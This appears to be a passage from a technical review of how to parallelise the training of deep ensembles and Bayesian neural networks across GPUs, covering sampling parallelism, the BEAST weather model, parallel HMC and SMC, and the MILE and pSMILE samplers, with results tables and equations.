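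and each member trains exactly as it would alone. It is important to add the losses here instead of averaging the predictions, which would train the members as one large network.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Horizontally Fused Training Array*, built this into a library that also covers convolutions. They had found that repeated single-GPU jobs, such as trials of different settings, took up 46% of the GPU time on a large research cluster while using the GPUs poorly. On three kinds of GPU, their library processed 2.4 to 11.5 times as many training examples per second as training one network at a time. It was 1.25 to 4.7 times as fast as running the networks as separate programs with Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU. Each separate program reserves its own working memory, about 1.5 GB in one test, and repeats the overhead of starting every operation.

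Training several networks at once on the same GPU is the one case where parallel training reduces GPU-hours. The number of calculations stays the same, but the GPU uses more of its capacity. The gains end when the GPU is fully busy or its memory is full. For a network that classifies 3D shapes, Wang and colleagues could fit nine copies on a GPU with 16 GB of memory and 25 on one with 40 GB.

The members need not have the same shape. *TabPack* (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2026) trains tens or hundreds of small networks for tabular data together, with different widths, depths and learning rates. It pads the narrower networks with zeros to match the widest, which wastes some arithmetic, and removes networks from the stack once they stop improving. It then builds an ensemble from the best combination it has found.

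Batching saves less time for larger networks. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) measured training times for three networks that predict forces between atoms. With 32 members, an epoch took 2.7, 6.9 and 17 times as long as for a single model, depending on the network. Even for the slimmest network, extra members added relatively little time only up to about eight members, when the GPU was fully used. Beyond that, the time grew in proportion to the number of members. Members of a shallow ensemble share most of their weights, so batching might save even less time for entirely separate networks.

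### Push, a library for ensembles on several GPUs

*Push* (Huang, Camaño and colleagues, 2023) describes a library that assigns the members of an ensemble to GPUs and lets them exchange messages. If a GPU has too little memory for all its members, the library moves some of them to the computer's main memory and swaps them back in when needed. Each network must fit on one GPU because the library cannot split a network across several.

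One study tested three methods on one, two and four GPUs. For deep ensembles, doubling both the number of members and the number of GPUs left the time per epoch about the same. MultiSWAG also scaled well, because each member collects its weights independently.

Stein variational gradient descent scaled worst. Like the repulsive ensembles described earlier, it pushes members apart, so each member's update depends on the weights and gradients of all the others. The number of pairs grows from 28 with eight members to 496 with 32, and comparing them soon takes longer than training the networks.

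The next table shows how MultiSWAG scaled with vision transformers of different sizes. The number of members grew with the number of GPUs, so the relative time would ideally stay at 1. The last column gives the real speed-up, which is four divided by the relative time on four GPUs. The last row comes from a separate stress test.

| Weights per member | Members per GPU | Relative time, 2 GPUs | Relative time, 4 GPUs | Speed-up on 4 GPUs |
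|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 million | 1 | 1.04 | 1.45 | 2.8 |
| 57 million | 8 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 2.7 |
| 7.6 million | 64 | 1.14 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 million | 256 | 1.53 | 3.81 | 1.05 |

Four GPUs were hardly faster than one at training an ensemble of 1,024 tiny networks. Push runs all the GPUs from one central program, which has to switch between members, and with tiny networks this switching takes up much of the time. The ensemble method can't be the cause, because the members don't communicate during training. Huang and colleagues expect better scheduling to help. Running a separate program for each GPU would probably also bring the speed-up closer to fourfold, and stacking the tiny members on each GPU would reduce the switching.

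### Dividing the weight samples of one BNN

A single BNN has no members to divide, but variational training often uses several weight samples for each update, and these can run on different GPUs. Özdemir, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*, tested this in detail. With $S$ weight samples and $P$ GPUs, one update works as follows:

1. Every GPU loads the same batch of data and applies its own random augmentation, such as cropping or flipping the images.
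2. Each GPU draws $S/P$ weight samples $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ with its own random seed.
3. It runs the network with these samples and computes the gradients for $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
4. The GPUs average their gradients and all make the same update.

With 16 samples split across four GPUs, each GPU handles four samples and needs as little as a quarter of the memory that one GPU would need for all 16. Memory is often the tighter limit, because training has to keep the intermediate results of every sample until it has computed the gradients.

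Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues divided both data and weight samamong GPUs in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019). They trained a mean-field ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 128 GPUs, using different weight samples for different images. An epoch took 76 seconds, compared with 44 for an ordinary network, mainly because their method needs a separate gradient for every image. The BNN had an ECE of 2.9%, compared with 6.4% for an ordinary network trained with Adam, and its accuracy was slightly higher. This work predates the 2026 study by Özdemir and colleagues, who say that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored sampling parallelism for BNNs before. Their study adds a direct comparison between dividing samples and dividing data.

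### Why averaging gradients can change the loss

Suppose a classifier's loss is the negative logarithm of its average prediction. If $p_s$ is the probability that sample $s$ gives to the true class, a single GPU with all the samples computes

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_s\Bigr)$$

If each GPU has only one sample, it can only take the logarithm of its own $p_s$. Averaging the gradients then has the same effect as averaging the losses:

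$$-\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_s = -\log\Bigl(\prod_{s=1}^{S}p_s\Bigr)^{1/S}$$

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the arithmetic mean of the probabilities has become a geometric mean. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this raises the loss from 0.693 to 1.204.

The two losses also train the network differently. With the arithmetic mean, the gradient of $\log p_s$ has a weight proportional to $p_s$, so the sample that was right gets 90% of the weight in this example. With the geometric mean, each sample gets 50%. This puts more pressure on every sample to be right by itself and leaves less room for samples to make up for each other's mistakes. If each GPU has several samples, the loss uses an arithmetic mean on each GPU and then a geometric mean across GPUs, so the result is in between.

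For standard variational inference, the geometric version is the right one. Its objective contains $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D|w)]$, an average of logarithms, so averaging the gradients introduces no error. It is inexact only for losses that depend on a combined prediction, such as a regression loss that uses the mean and standard deviation of the samples. In that case, the GPUs can also exchange the mean and standard deviation, which makes the calculation exact. Özdemir and colleagues mostly averaged only the gradients and found that training behaved very similarly.

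### How well it scaled

In the first of two kinds of test, Özdemir and colleagues increased the number of samples with the number of GPUs, so each GPU always had the same amount of work. A small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 scaled almost perfectly from one sample on one GPU to 16 samples on 16 GPUs. At that batch size, 16 samples would not have fit on one GPU.

In the second test, the total stayed at 16 samples while the number of GPUs grew. Data parallelism was faster per epoch than sampling parallelism, with a nearly ideal speed-up when the GPUs were fully busy. Sampling parallelism was slower because every GPU has to load the whole batch, and loading images took a substantial part of the time. A hybrid that divided samples within each computer and data between computers also scaled less than ideally.

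Small networks benefit less from extra processors. One network with two hidden layers of 128 units forecasts German electricity use with Monte Carlo dropout. Its efficiency dropped sharply beyond four GPUs, even when the number of samples grew in proportion to the GPUs. Each GPU did too little calculation to make up for the time spent on communication. Each computer in the cluster had four GPUs, so the slower connections between computers probably contributed to the drop.

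Sampling parallelism is most useful for models that barely fit on a GPU. With a weather model of over 200 million weights, each GPU had room for only one training example and two weight samples. Data parallelism can't divide a single example, but sampling parallelism allowed 16 weight samples on eight GPUs. Efficiency was above 90% on up to four GPUs and 80% on eight. Özdemir and colleagues did not train this model to completion, so the test doesn't measure the quality of its forecasts.

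None of these tests used an ensemble of BNNs, but dividing the work by member should combine easily with dividing it by sample. Five BNNs with 16 samples each could train on 20 GPUs, with four GPUs for each BNN. GPUs would exchange gradients only with others training the same BNN.

### Varied augmentation and calibration

Sampling parallelism took longer per epoch than data parallelism but needed fewer epochs. The two methods took a similar total time to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10, though sampling parallelism was slightly faster.

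The likely reason is augmentation. With 16 GPUs and 16 weight samples, data parallelism means each image is cropped at random once per epoch, and all 16 samples use that crop. With sampling parallelism, each GPU crops the image differently, so the network learns from 16 versions of it in the same number of network runs. When Özdemir and colleagues forced all the GPUs to use the same augmentation, accuracy rose noticeably more slowly.

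The calibration error was also lower. The next table shows its mean absolute value for the vision transformer on 16 GPUs with 16 samples.

| Batch size | Data parallelism | Sampling parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.141 | 0.121 |
| 512 | 0.140 | 0.112 |
| 1,024 | 0.175 | 0.066 |
| 2,048 | 0.153 | 0.053 |

At a batch size of 2,048, sampling parallelism had about a third of the calibration error of data parallelism. Varied augmentation probably explains much of the difference, but the test with identical augmentation measured only accuracy, so it can't confirm this. Rescaling the predictions with a temperature might also have closed much of the gap, but Özdemir and colleagues didn't do this.

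Data parallelism could also give every weight sample a different version of each image, by copying the image before augmenting it, though this takes extra memory and compute. The better calibration is therefore not in itself a reason to divide the work by sample.

### A Bayesian weather model on thousands of GPUs

The largest use of this idea so far is BEAST, which Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues (2026) describe in *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling*. BEAST is a single mean-field BNN that forecasts the weather 12 and 24 hours ahead on a global grid with points about 30 km apart. It can forecast further ahead by using its own forecasts as input. One input takes up several hundred megabytes, so training needs several GPUs even with one weight sample.

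They trained a version with 700 million parameters on 384 nodes of the JUPITER supercomputer, each with four GPUs. The work was divided along four axes:

- Domain parallelism divides the map into four regions.
- Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the channels of the data in two. Together with the four regions, this spreads one copy of the network over eight GPUs.
- Uncertainty parallelism runs 48 copies on the same input, with two weight samples each, which makes 96 samples per update.
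- Data parallelism repeats all this for four different inputs.

The total is $8\times48\times4=1{,}536$ GPUs. Dividing the work only by data would have required a batch of 192 inputs, but weather models start to get worse at batches of around 16 to 32.

BEAST's loss depends on the mean and standard deviation of all 96 forecasts, and Kieckhefen and colleagues compute these exactly. Each group of GPUs sends only the sum of its forecasts and the sum of their squares. If the totals over $m$ forecasts are $A$ and $Q$, the mean is $A/m$ and the variance is $Q/m-(A/m)^2$. Suppose one group forecasts 1 and 2, and another forecasts 3 and 6. The totals are 12 and 50, so the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{3.5}\approx 1.87$. Averaging the two groups' standard deviations, 0.5 and 1.5, would give 1.0, because it ignores the difference between the groups' means.

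Training took 983,350 updates. At the reported speed of 25.45 hours per epoch, they would take almost 12 days, or about 428,000 GPU-hours. A single group of eight GPUs would have taken up to six years to do the same work.

A larger version with 2.4 billion parameters reached a peak of 3.96 EFLOP/s, or $3.96\times10^{18}$ calculations per second, on 20,480 GPUs, which was 74% of what perfect scaling would have given. The run was only a speed test because training this version to completion would have taken too long.

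Adding weight samples scaled less well. When Kieckhefen and colleagues extended the 700-million-parameter model to 2,048 nodes this way, efficiency fell to 52% in training but only to 82% in prediction. Training was less efficient because all the groups have to combine their forecasts to compute the loss, whereas they can work independently during prediction.

### BEAST's forecasts

Kieckhefen and colleagues tested the trained model on weather from 2022 against FGN, a leading AI model from Google DeepMind, and the IFS ensemble, a set of conventional physics-based forecasts. For wind and temperature near the surface and higher up, BEAST's forecasts were as good or better, and its uncertainty was much better calibrated. The researchers measured calibration by comparing the spread of the forecasts with their error.

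BEAST also did well on three extreme events. Its average forecast followed the track of Cyclone Damien, which hit Australia in 2020, and the spread of its forecasts enclosed the real track. It predicted a European heat wave and a freeze several days ahead, with errors similar to or lower than those of a physics-based forecast. Three chosen events are too few to show how reliably it predicts extreme weather.

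It is unclear how much of this success comes from the distribution over weights. BEAST also feeds random numbers into its layers to represent the unpredictability of the atmosphere, and this noise produces varied forecasts too. There was no comparison with a version that had the noise but fixed weights, which would have separated the two effects. FGN combines noise with a deep ensemble, but it differs from BEAST in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that a BNN is better than an ensemble of ordinary networks.

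More weight samples improved the forecasts at first. For temperature 12 hours ahead, the root mean squared error was 0.751 with eight forecasts, 0.729 with 32, 0.724 with 96 and 0.723 with 768. Going from 96 to 768 took eight times as many network runs and reduced the error by less than 0.2%.

A 15-day forecast took about 16 seconds regardless of the number of samples, but only because the number of GPUs rose from 128 in the smallest test to 3,072 in the largest. BEAST's speed advantage over FGN also comes from using more processors. FGN takes just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, while BEAST takes 16 to 17 seconds on four GPUs, or more than 60 GPU-seconds. BEAST is therefore three to four times faster with about the same total processor time, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ.

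## Can sampling from the posterior be made affordable by running chains in parallel?

Running chains in parallel makes sampling faster, but it still takes a lot of compute because every chain needs a long warm-up before its samples are usable. Newer methods shorten the warm-up by starting from trained networks. On networks with up to 22 million weights, these methods mostly had a lower negative log-likelihood than deep ensembles with the same number of members. Training took roughly two to five times as long where researchers reported times, and predictions need many more network runs.

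Sampling with HMC is attractive because it approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough, without assuming that the posterior has a simple shape around one solution. HMC produces a chain of weight settings, each computed from the one before. Several chains from different starting points form a Bayesian ensemble, with one chain per member.

### A reference run on 512 processors

Izmailov and colleagues ran their HMC benchmark on 512 TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks). Each TPU held 80 of the 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images and a copy of the current weights, and the TPUs combined their gradients at every leapfrog step. They therefore used most of the hardware to make each step faster.

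The number of steps per sample came from a rule. If the prior's standard deviation is $\alpha$, they recommend simulating the particle for a time $\pi\alpha/2$. For a spherical Gaussian, that makes the new position independent of the old one. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, the number of steps is

$$\frac{\pi\sqrt{1/5}}{2\times10^{-5}} \approx 70{,}248$$

Each sample required 70,248 steps, and each step counts as one epoch because it uses the whole training set. The run used three chains, with the first 50 samples of each discarded as warm-up and the next 240 kept. The total was $3\times290\times70{,}248$, or about 61 million epochs, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks. A sample took about an hour, so the run would have taken around 12 days even with all three chains running in parallel.

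The table compares one HMC chain with methods that need less compute. Agreement is the share of images that a method assigns to the same class as HMC does. The HMC chain is compared with the other two chains. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a sampler that adds random noise to ordinary training steps on small batches. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
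|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| Ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Mean-field BNN | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 |

On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate than the deep ensemble and had a better log-likelihood. Izmailov and colleagues trained every method without data augmentation, because random crops and flips have no clear place in the formula for the posterior. Augmentation, which ordinary networks can use freely, probably explains most of the difference between this result and the comparison by Seligmann and colleagues, in which a deep ensemble reached 94.4% accuracy.

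HMC's ECE was about as good as the deep ensemble's. HMC's AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the deep ensemble, and the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-100. A single network with a Mahalanobis-distance detector reached an AUROC of 0.991 on house numbers and 0.882 on CIFAR-100.

On corrupted images, HMC was no better than one ordinary network and six points worse than the deep ensemble. The likely cause is the undetermined weights described in the section on unfamiliar inputs. SGLD did best, even though one run took only 10,000 epochs.

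### Whether the three chains agree

About 91% of HMC's predicted probabilities passed the convergence check described in the first section. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) applied a different test to the same samples, counting the images for which all three chains chose the same class. The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images, but on less than 60% of those with some kinds of corruption.

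Chains could disagree because each has a limited number of samples. To test this, Sharma and colleagues made artificial chains by drawing samples at random, with replacement, from the first chain. These agreed on more than 94% of images in every test. The real chains therefore differ by much more than sampling noise, and each has probably explored only part of the posterior. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the samples do not faithfully represent the Bayesian prediction and that more chains would probably find new regions.

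This is a serious objection to treating HMC as the exact answer, especially on corrupted images, and it is also a reason to run more chains. Izmailov and colleagues found that two or three chains did only slightly better than one with the same total compute, but they measured this on ordinary test data, where the chains mostly agree.

### Why more chains cannot replace the warm-up

A chain starts from weights that are usually far from any region of high posterior probability, and its early samples reflect the starting point. If the warm-up takes $B$ iterations and the chains together must produce $S$ samples, then $P$ parallel chains take

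$$B + \frac{S}{P}\ \text{iterations of elapsed time, and}\quad PB + S\ \text{iterations of compute.}$$

With the benchmark's $B=50$ and $S=720$, one chain would need 770 iterations, and three would need 290 each. With 720 chains, each would need 51 iterations, so sampling would be only 15 times as fast as with one chain and would use 48 times the compute. Those 51 iterations would still take 3.6 million epochs in sequence, compared with 500 for an ordinary network.

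The number of samples often isn't what limits accuracy. In Izmailov and colleagues' later study of corrupted digits, an HMC network's accuracy on clean digits was 98.2% with ten samples and 98.3% with 1,200. Difficult inputs do need more samples. On digits with added stripes, accuracy rose from 28% with ten samples to 38% with 1,200, but 100 were enough to reach 35%.

Cutting the warm-up short leaves a bias that all the parallel chains share, so averaging more chains reduces the random error but not the bias. The bias shrinks roughly like $e^{-b}$, where $b$ is the length of the warm-up measured in the time a chain takes to produce a nearly independent sample. The warm-up must therefore grow with $\log P$, where $P$ is the number of chains, if the total error is to keep falling as chains are added.

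### Parallel sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves a whole population of weight settings, called particles, gradually from the prior to the posterior. In the version by Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, $P$ separate groups of $N$ particles pass through the intermediate distributions

$$\pi_j(w) \propto p(D|w)^{\lambda_j}\,p(w), \qquad 0=\lambda_0<\lambda_1<\dots<\lambda_J=1$$

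At $\lambda=0$ the data have no influence, and at $\lambda=1$ they have their full influence. Each group does the following:

1. Draw $N$ particles from the prior and set a running product $Z$ to 1.
2. Raise $\lambda$ and give each particle $w_i$ the score $p(D|w_i)^{\lambda_j-\lambda_{j-1}}$, which is higher if the particle fits the data better. The increase in $\lambda$ has to be small enough that a few particles don't take nearly all of the total score.
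3. Multiply $Z$ by the average score.
4. Draw $N$ new particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Good particles get copied and poor ones disappear.
5. Move every particle with several steps of HMC or a similar sampler that targets $\pi_j$, so that the copies separate.
6. Return to step 2 until $\lambda$ reaches 1.

The final prediction is a weighted average of the groups' predictions $\bar p_p$:

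$$\hat p = \sum_{p=1}^{P}\omega_p\,\bar p_p, \qquad \omega_p = \frac{Z_p}{\sum_{q}Z_q}$$

If two groups assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to a class, and their $Z$ values are 3 and 1, weighting by $Z$ gives 0.8, while a plain average gives 0.7.

These weights are what make the method consistent, meaning that it converges to the right answer as the number of groups grows. $Z_p$ is the group's estimate of $p(D)$, so a group that never finds a good region counts for little. Each group is slightly biased because it has a limited number of particles, and a plain average would keep that bias however many groups there were. Liang and colleagues prove that with their weights, the expected squared error is at most

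$$\frac{C}{NP}$$

for some constant $C$. Going from one group to eight cuts this bound by a factor of eight, and hence the typical error by a factor of about 2.8. The groups exchange nothing until the end, and the time per group does not have to grow with $P$, unlike the warm-up of parallel chains. The proof assumes that the likelihood has upper and lower bounds and that the moves in step 5 mix well.

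SMC can also sample modes in the right proportions. In a test with 20% of the probability around one centre and 80% around another, SMC with enough moves per stage converged, while HMC did not. The share of parallel HMC chains that end up in each mode can depend on where the chains started.

The weights could cause trouble on large datasets, though. If two groups' estimates of $\log p(D)$ differ by just 0.001 per training example, then with 50,000 examples their $Z$ values differ by a factor of $e^{50}$, and one group gets practically all the weight.

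Parallel SMC also has a minimum running time, because its stages run in sequence and the particles need time to move at each one. With too little time, $C$ becomes so large that adding groups no longer helps in practice. Liang and colleagues put the minimum at more than ten times the length of one ordinary training run, though the limit isn't sharp. When they gave SMC and HMC less time than this on MNIST, both levelled off at a worse result than a very long HMC run, however many groups or chains they added. Above the minimum, both matched the long run.

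### Centring the prior on a trained network

To get below this minimum, Liang and colleagues change the prior. They first train an ordinary network with weights $\hat w$, then replace the usual prior $\mathcal N(0, vI)$ with

$$\mathcal N(\hat w,\; s\,v\,I)$$

where $s$ is below one half. As $s$ approaches zero, the result approaches the trained network. Setting $s=1$ and moving the centre back to zero restores the original posterior. In the main tests $s$ is 1/10, and with $v=0.1$ the prior's standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.10. The sampler starts near a good solution and has a smaller region to explore.

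The first test used 1,000 training images and 200 validation images of the digits 0 to 7. The OOD inputs included the digits 8 and 9, white noise and digits with noise added. Each method used ten networks or particles unless the table gives another number. "Epochs" means sequential epochs, so epochs that members run in parallel are counted once.

| Method | Epochs | Accuracy (%) | NLL | Epistemic, correct | Epistemic, wrong | Epistemic, OOD |
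|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 176 | 92.4 | 0.246 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble, 80 members | 178 | 92.5 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| SMC, full posterior | 173 | 79.7 | 0.623 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| HMC, full posterior | 160 | 78.4 | 1.273 | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
| SMC, anchored | 170 | 92.2 | 0.267 | 0.026 | 0.129 | 0.202 |
| SMC, anchored, 80 particles | 178 | 93.3 | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.273 | 0.378 |
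| HMC, anchored | 160 | 93.0 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.265 | 0.459 |
| Long HMC run | 20,000 | 93.6 | 0.222 | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |

In so little time, sampling from the full posterior failed. Accuracy was 78% to 80%, and HMC was almost as uncertain about its correct predictions as about its wrong ones. With anchoring, accuracy recovered, reaching 93.0% for HMC, compared with 92.4% for the deep ensemble. Anchored HMC's uncertainty on OOD inputs (0.459) was also much closer to the long run's than the deep ensemble's was (0.122). Going from 10 to 80 members hardly changed the deep ensemble's results but clearly improved those of anchored SMC.

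Higher epistemic uncertainty on OOD inputs does not by itself mean better detection. Anchored HMC was also more uncertain about its correct predictions, and the deep ensemble's uncertainty rose proportionally more on OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues ran a more informative test, training a small classifier on each method's uncertainty scores to predict which answers would be wrong, with every OOD input counted as wrong. Its AUROC was 0.855 for the deep ensemble and 0.885 for anchored HMC. For anchored SMC, it was 0.824 with one group and 0.884 with eight. HMC's gain over the deep ensemble is modest, and the classifier's training data included OOD examples of the same kinds.

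The epoch counts also look too low. HMC has the same count with and without anchoring, so the count apparently excludes training the network at the centre. Including it would roughly double the elapsed time.

Anchoring also changes the target, so however long the sampler runs, it converges to the posterior under the new prior, not the original one. Because the new prior depends on the training data, the data count twice, although Liang and colleagues saw little overfitting. All particles explore the area around one solution, so the ensemble may lose some of the variety that separate training runs provide. Liang and colleagues suggest giving each process its own trained network.

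Staying near a trained solution should also reduce HMC's weakness on corrupted images.

Sharma and colleagues restrict the sampler more drastically by fixing most of the weights. On a regression problem with one input and about 50 examples, they ran HMC only on the first hidden layer and kept the other weights at their trained values. The uncertainty estimates looked much like those from sampling every weight, and training was about seven times as fast. On small tabular datasets, predictions improved at first as they sampled more of the weights, then levelled off. For inputs from a gap in the training data, sampling more weights eventually made predictions worse.

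### Starting each chain from a member of a deep ensemble

Microcanonical Langevin ensembles (MILE) keep the original prior and change only where the chains start. The method, described in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025), first trains an ordinary deep ensemble, then starts one chain from each member. Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps, during which the method tunes its own settings, and then 10,000 sampling steps. Keeping every tenth or every hundredth sampling step gives 1,000 or 100 weight samples per chain.

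The sampler moves through weight space at constant speed and changes only its direction $u$, a vector of length 1. For a network with $d$ weights, the motion is

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I-uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla\log p(w|D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dW\right)$$

where $dW$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The gradient turns the motion towards higher posterior probability, the noise stops it from following one path for too long, and the factor $I-uu^\top$ keeps the length of $u$ at 1.

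MILE omits HMC's acceptance test, which forces a sampler to take smaller steps as the number of weights grows. Omitting the test introduces a small bias, which MILE limits by choosing steps that keep the simulated energy nearly constant. A MILE chain always needs 120,000 gradient computations, two per step. The number varies between chains in the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a standard form of HMC that chooses its own path lengths, so a parallel NUTS run takes as long as its slowest chain.

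Sommer and colleagues compared the methods on six tabular datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The table gives NLL and time in minutes. The NUTS chains also started from trained networks, and the sampling times do not include the time to train the ensemble.

| Dataset | NLL, deep ensemble | NLL, NUTS | NLL, MILE | Training the ensemble | NUTS sampling | MILE sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
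| Airfoil | −0.024 | −0.558 | −0.612 | 0.62 | 2.25 | 0.84 |
| Bike sharing | −0.390 | −0.625 | −0.645 | 5.67 | 48.29 | 5.40 |
| Concrete | 0.072 | −0.301 | −0.336 | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.77 |
| Energy | −1.227 | −2.072 | −2.300 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Protein | 1.024 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 12.37 | 152.85 | 19.50 |
| Yacht | −1.623 | −2.674 | −2.859 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

MILE had the lowest NLL on all six datasets, and on the two largest it sampled eight to nine times as fast as NUTS. Its total runtime was two to five times that of the deep ensemble. A deep ensemble with more members would have been a fairer comparison, but extra members would probably not have closed such large gaps in NLL.

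The gains were smaller on images and text. The next table gives NLL for networks with up to about 106,000 weights. IMDB is a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

| Dataset and number of weights | One network | One chain | Deep ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7,452 | 0.299 | 0.209 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 7,452 | 0.725 | 0.684 | 0.486 | 0.430 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 61,706 | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.216 |
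| IMDB, 68,448 | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| IMDB, 106,190 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.491 |

For the smallest image networks, several chains did much better than one. With the larger Fashion-MNIST network, a single chain matched the whole deep ensemble, and more chains added little. On one of the IMDB tasks, MILE had no advantage.

MILE does not guarantee that the ensemble represents the whole posterior. Each chain mostly explores the region around its starting point. All chains count equally, as in a deep ensemble, whereas parallel SMC uses $Z$ weights to correct for how probable each region is.

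### Small batches and larger networks

Every MILE step uses the full training set, which rules out large datasets. The follow-up, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026), computes gradients on small batches instead. The noise in these gradients can supply the randomness that the sampler needs anyway.

This only works if the noise is about equally strong in every direction, because uneven noise pushes the sampler away from the posterior. The pSMILE method therefore tracks the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each weight's gradient and divides the gradient by it, up to a common factor. In a test on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with uneven noise, this lowered a measure of bias from 0.245 to 0.038. Some bias remains because the method treats the noise in different weights as independent.

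Large networks also needed protection against steps with large numerical errors. The ideal motion conserves energy, so a sudden change in energy indicates such an error. The sampler undoes any step whose energy error is above the estimated 98th percentile and restarts with zero momentum. When Sommer and colleagues removed this safeguard from a version without the noise correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 91% to 10%, the level of random guessing.

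pSMILE was tested on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, using ensembles of eight members, and on a vision transformer with 22 million weights, using ensembles of four. The transformer classified Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, NLL | Imagenette, accuracy (%) | Imagenette, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95 | 0.303 | 76.88 | 0.986 |
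| Cyclical SGLD | 91.40 | 0.258 | 76.38 | 0.782 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 91.04 | 0.291 | 75.78 | 0.784 |
| pSMILE | 91.35 | 0.260 | 77.32 | 0.771 |

All three samplers had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble. The difference between pSMILE and cyclical SGLD, an older method, was small. Running several chains clearly helped on CIFAR-10, where a single pSMILE chain had an NLL of 0.355, worse than the deep ensemble's. On Imagenette, the samplers improved NLL much more than accuracy, so fitting a temperature to the deep ensemble's averaged predictions might have closed part of the gap in NLL.

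They also trained a small language model with 10.8 million weights on Shakespeare's plays in modernised English. With four members, pSMILE lowered perplexity, the exponential of NLL, from 4.45 to 4.30. Stochastic gradient HMC reached 4.26 with its best step size, but at ten times that step size its perplexity rose to 10.9, while pSMILE still matched the deep ensemble. pSMILE's main advantage here is that it needs less careful tuning.

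Sampling took about 10% longer than ordinary training for the ResNet-18 and 2.6 times as long for the language model. Training and sampling eight ResNets took about as long as training 16 ordinary ones would, but Sommer and colleagues did not test an ensemble of that size. Prediction is a bigger obstacle, because eight chains with 100 samples each need 800 network runs per input, compared with eight for an ordinary ensemble of eight networks, and storing the weights takes about 36 GB instead of 0.36 GB.

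### What this means for large networks

These studies suggest that sampling is practical for small networks and possible for medium-sized ones. In *Position* (2026), Sommer and Rügamer, who also worked on MILE and pSMILE, argue that sampling is the future of Bayesian deep learning and that progress now depends more on robust, accessible workflows than on narrow improvements to algorithms.

The evidence for large networks is thin, partly because the ordinary networks in the CIFAR-10 test were weak. Zamyatin and colleagues got 94.1% accuracy and an NLL of 0.237 from a single ordinary ResNet-18, which is better than eight sampled chains did in the CIFAR-10 test. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests better ordinary training could improve predictions more than sampling did. The tests of pSMILE on these larger networks also covered only familiar kinds of data,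 so they don't show whether it helps with corrupted or OOD inputs.

These studies also did not sample from a language model with billions of weights. Sampling only a low-rank adapter would leave few enough weights for MILE or pSMILE to handle. But every gradient would still require a pass through the whole language model, and MILE's default schedule needs 120,000 gradients per chain, each computed on the full training set.
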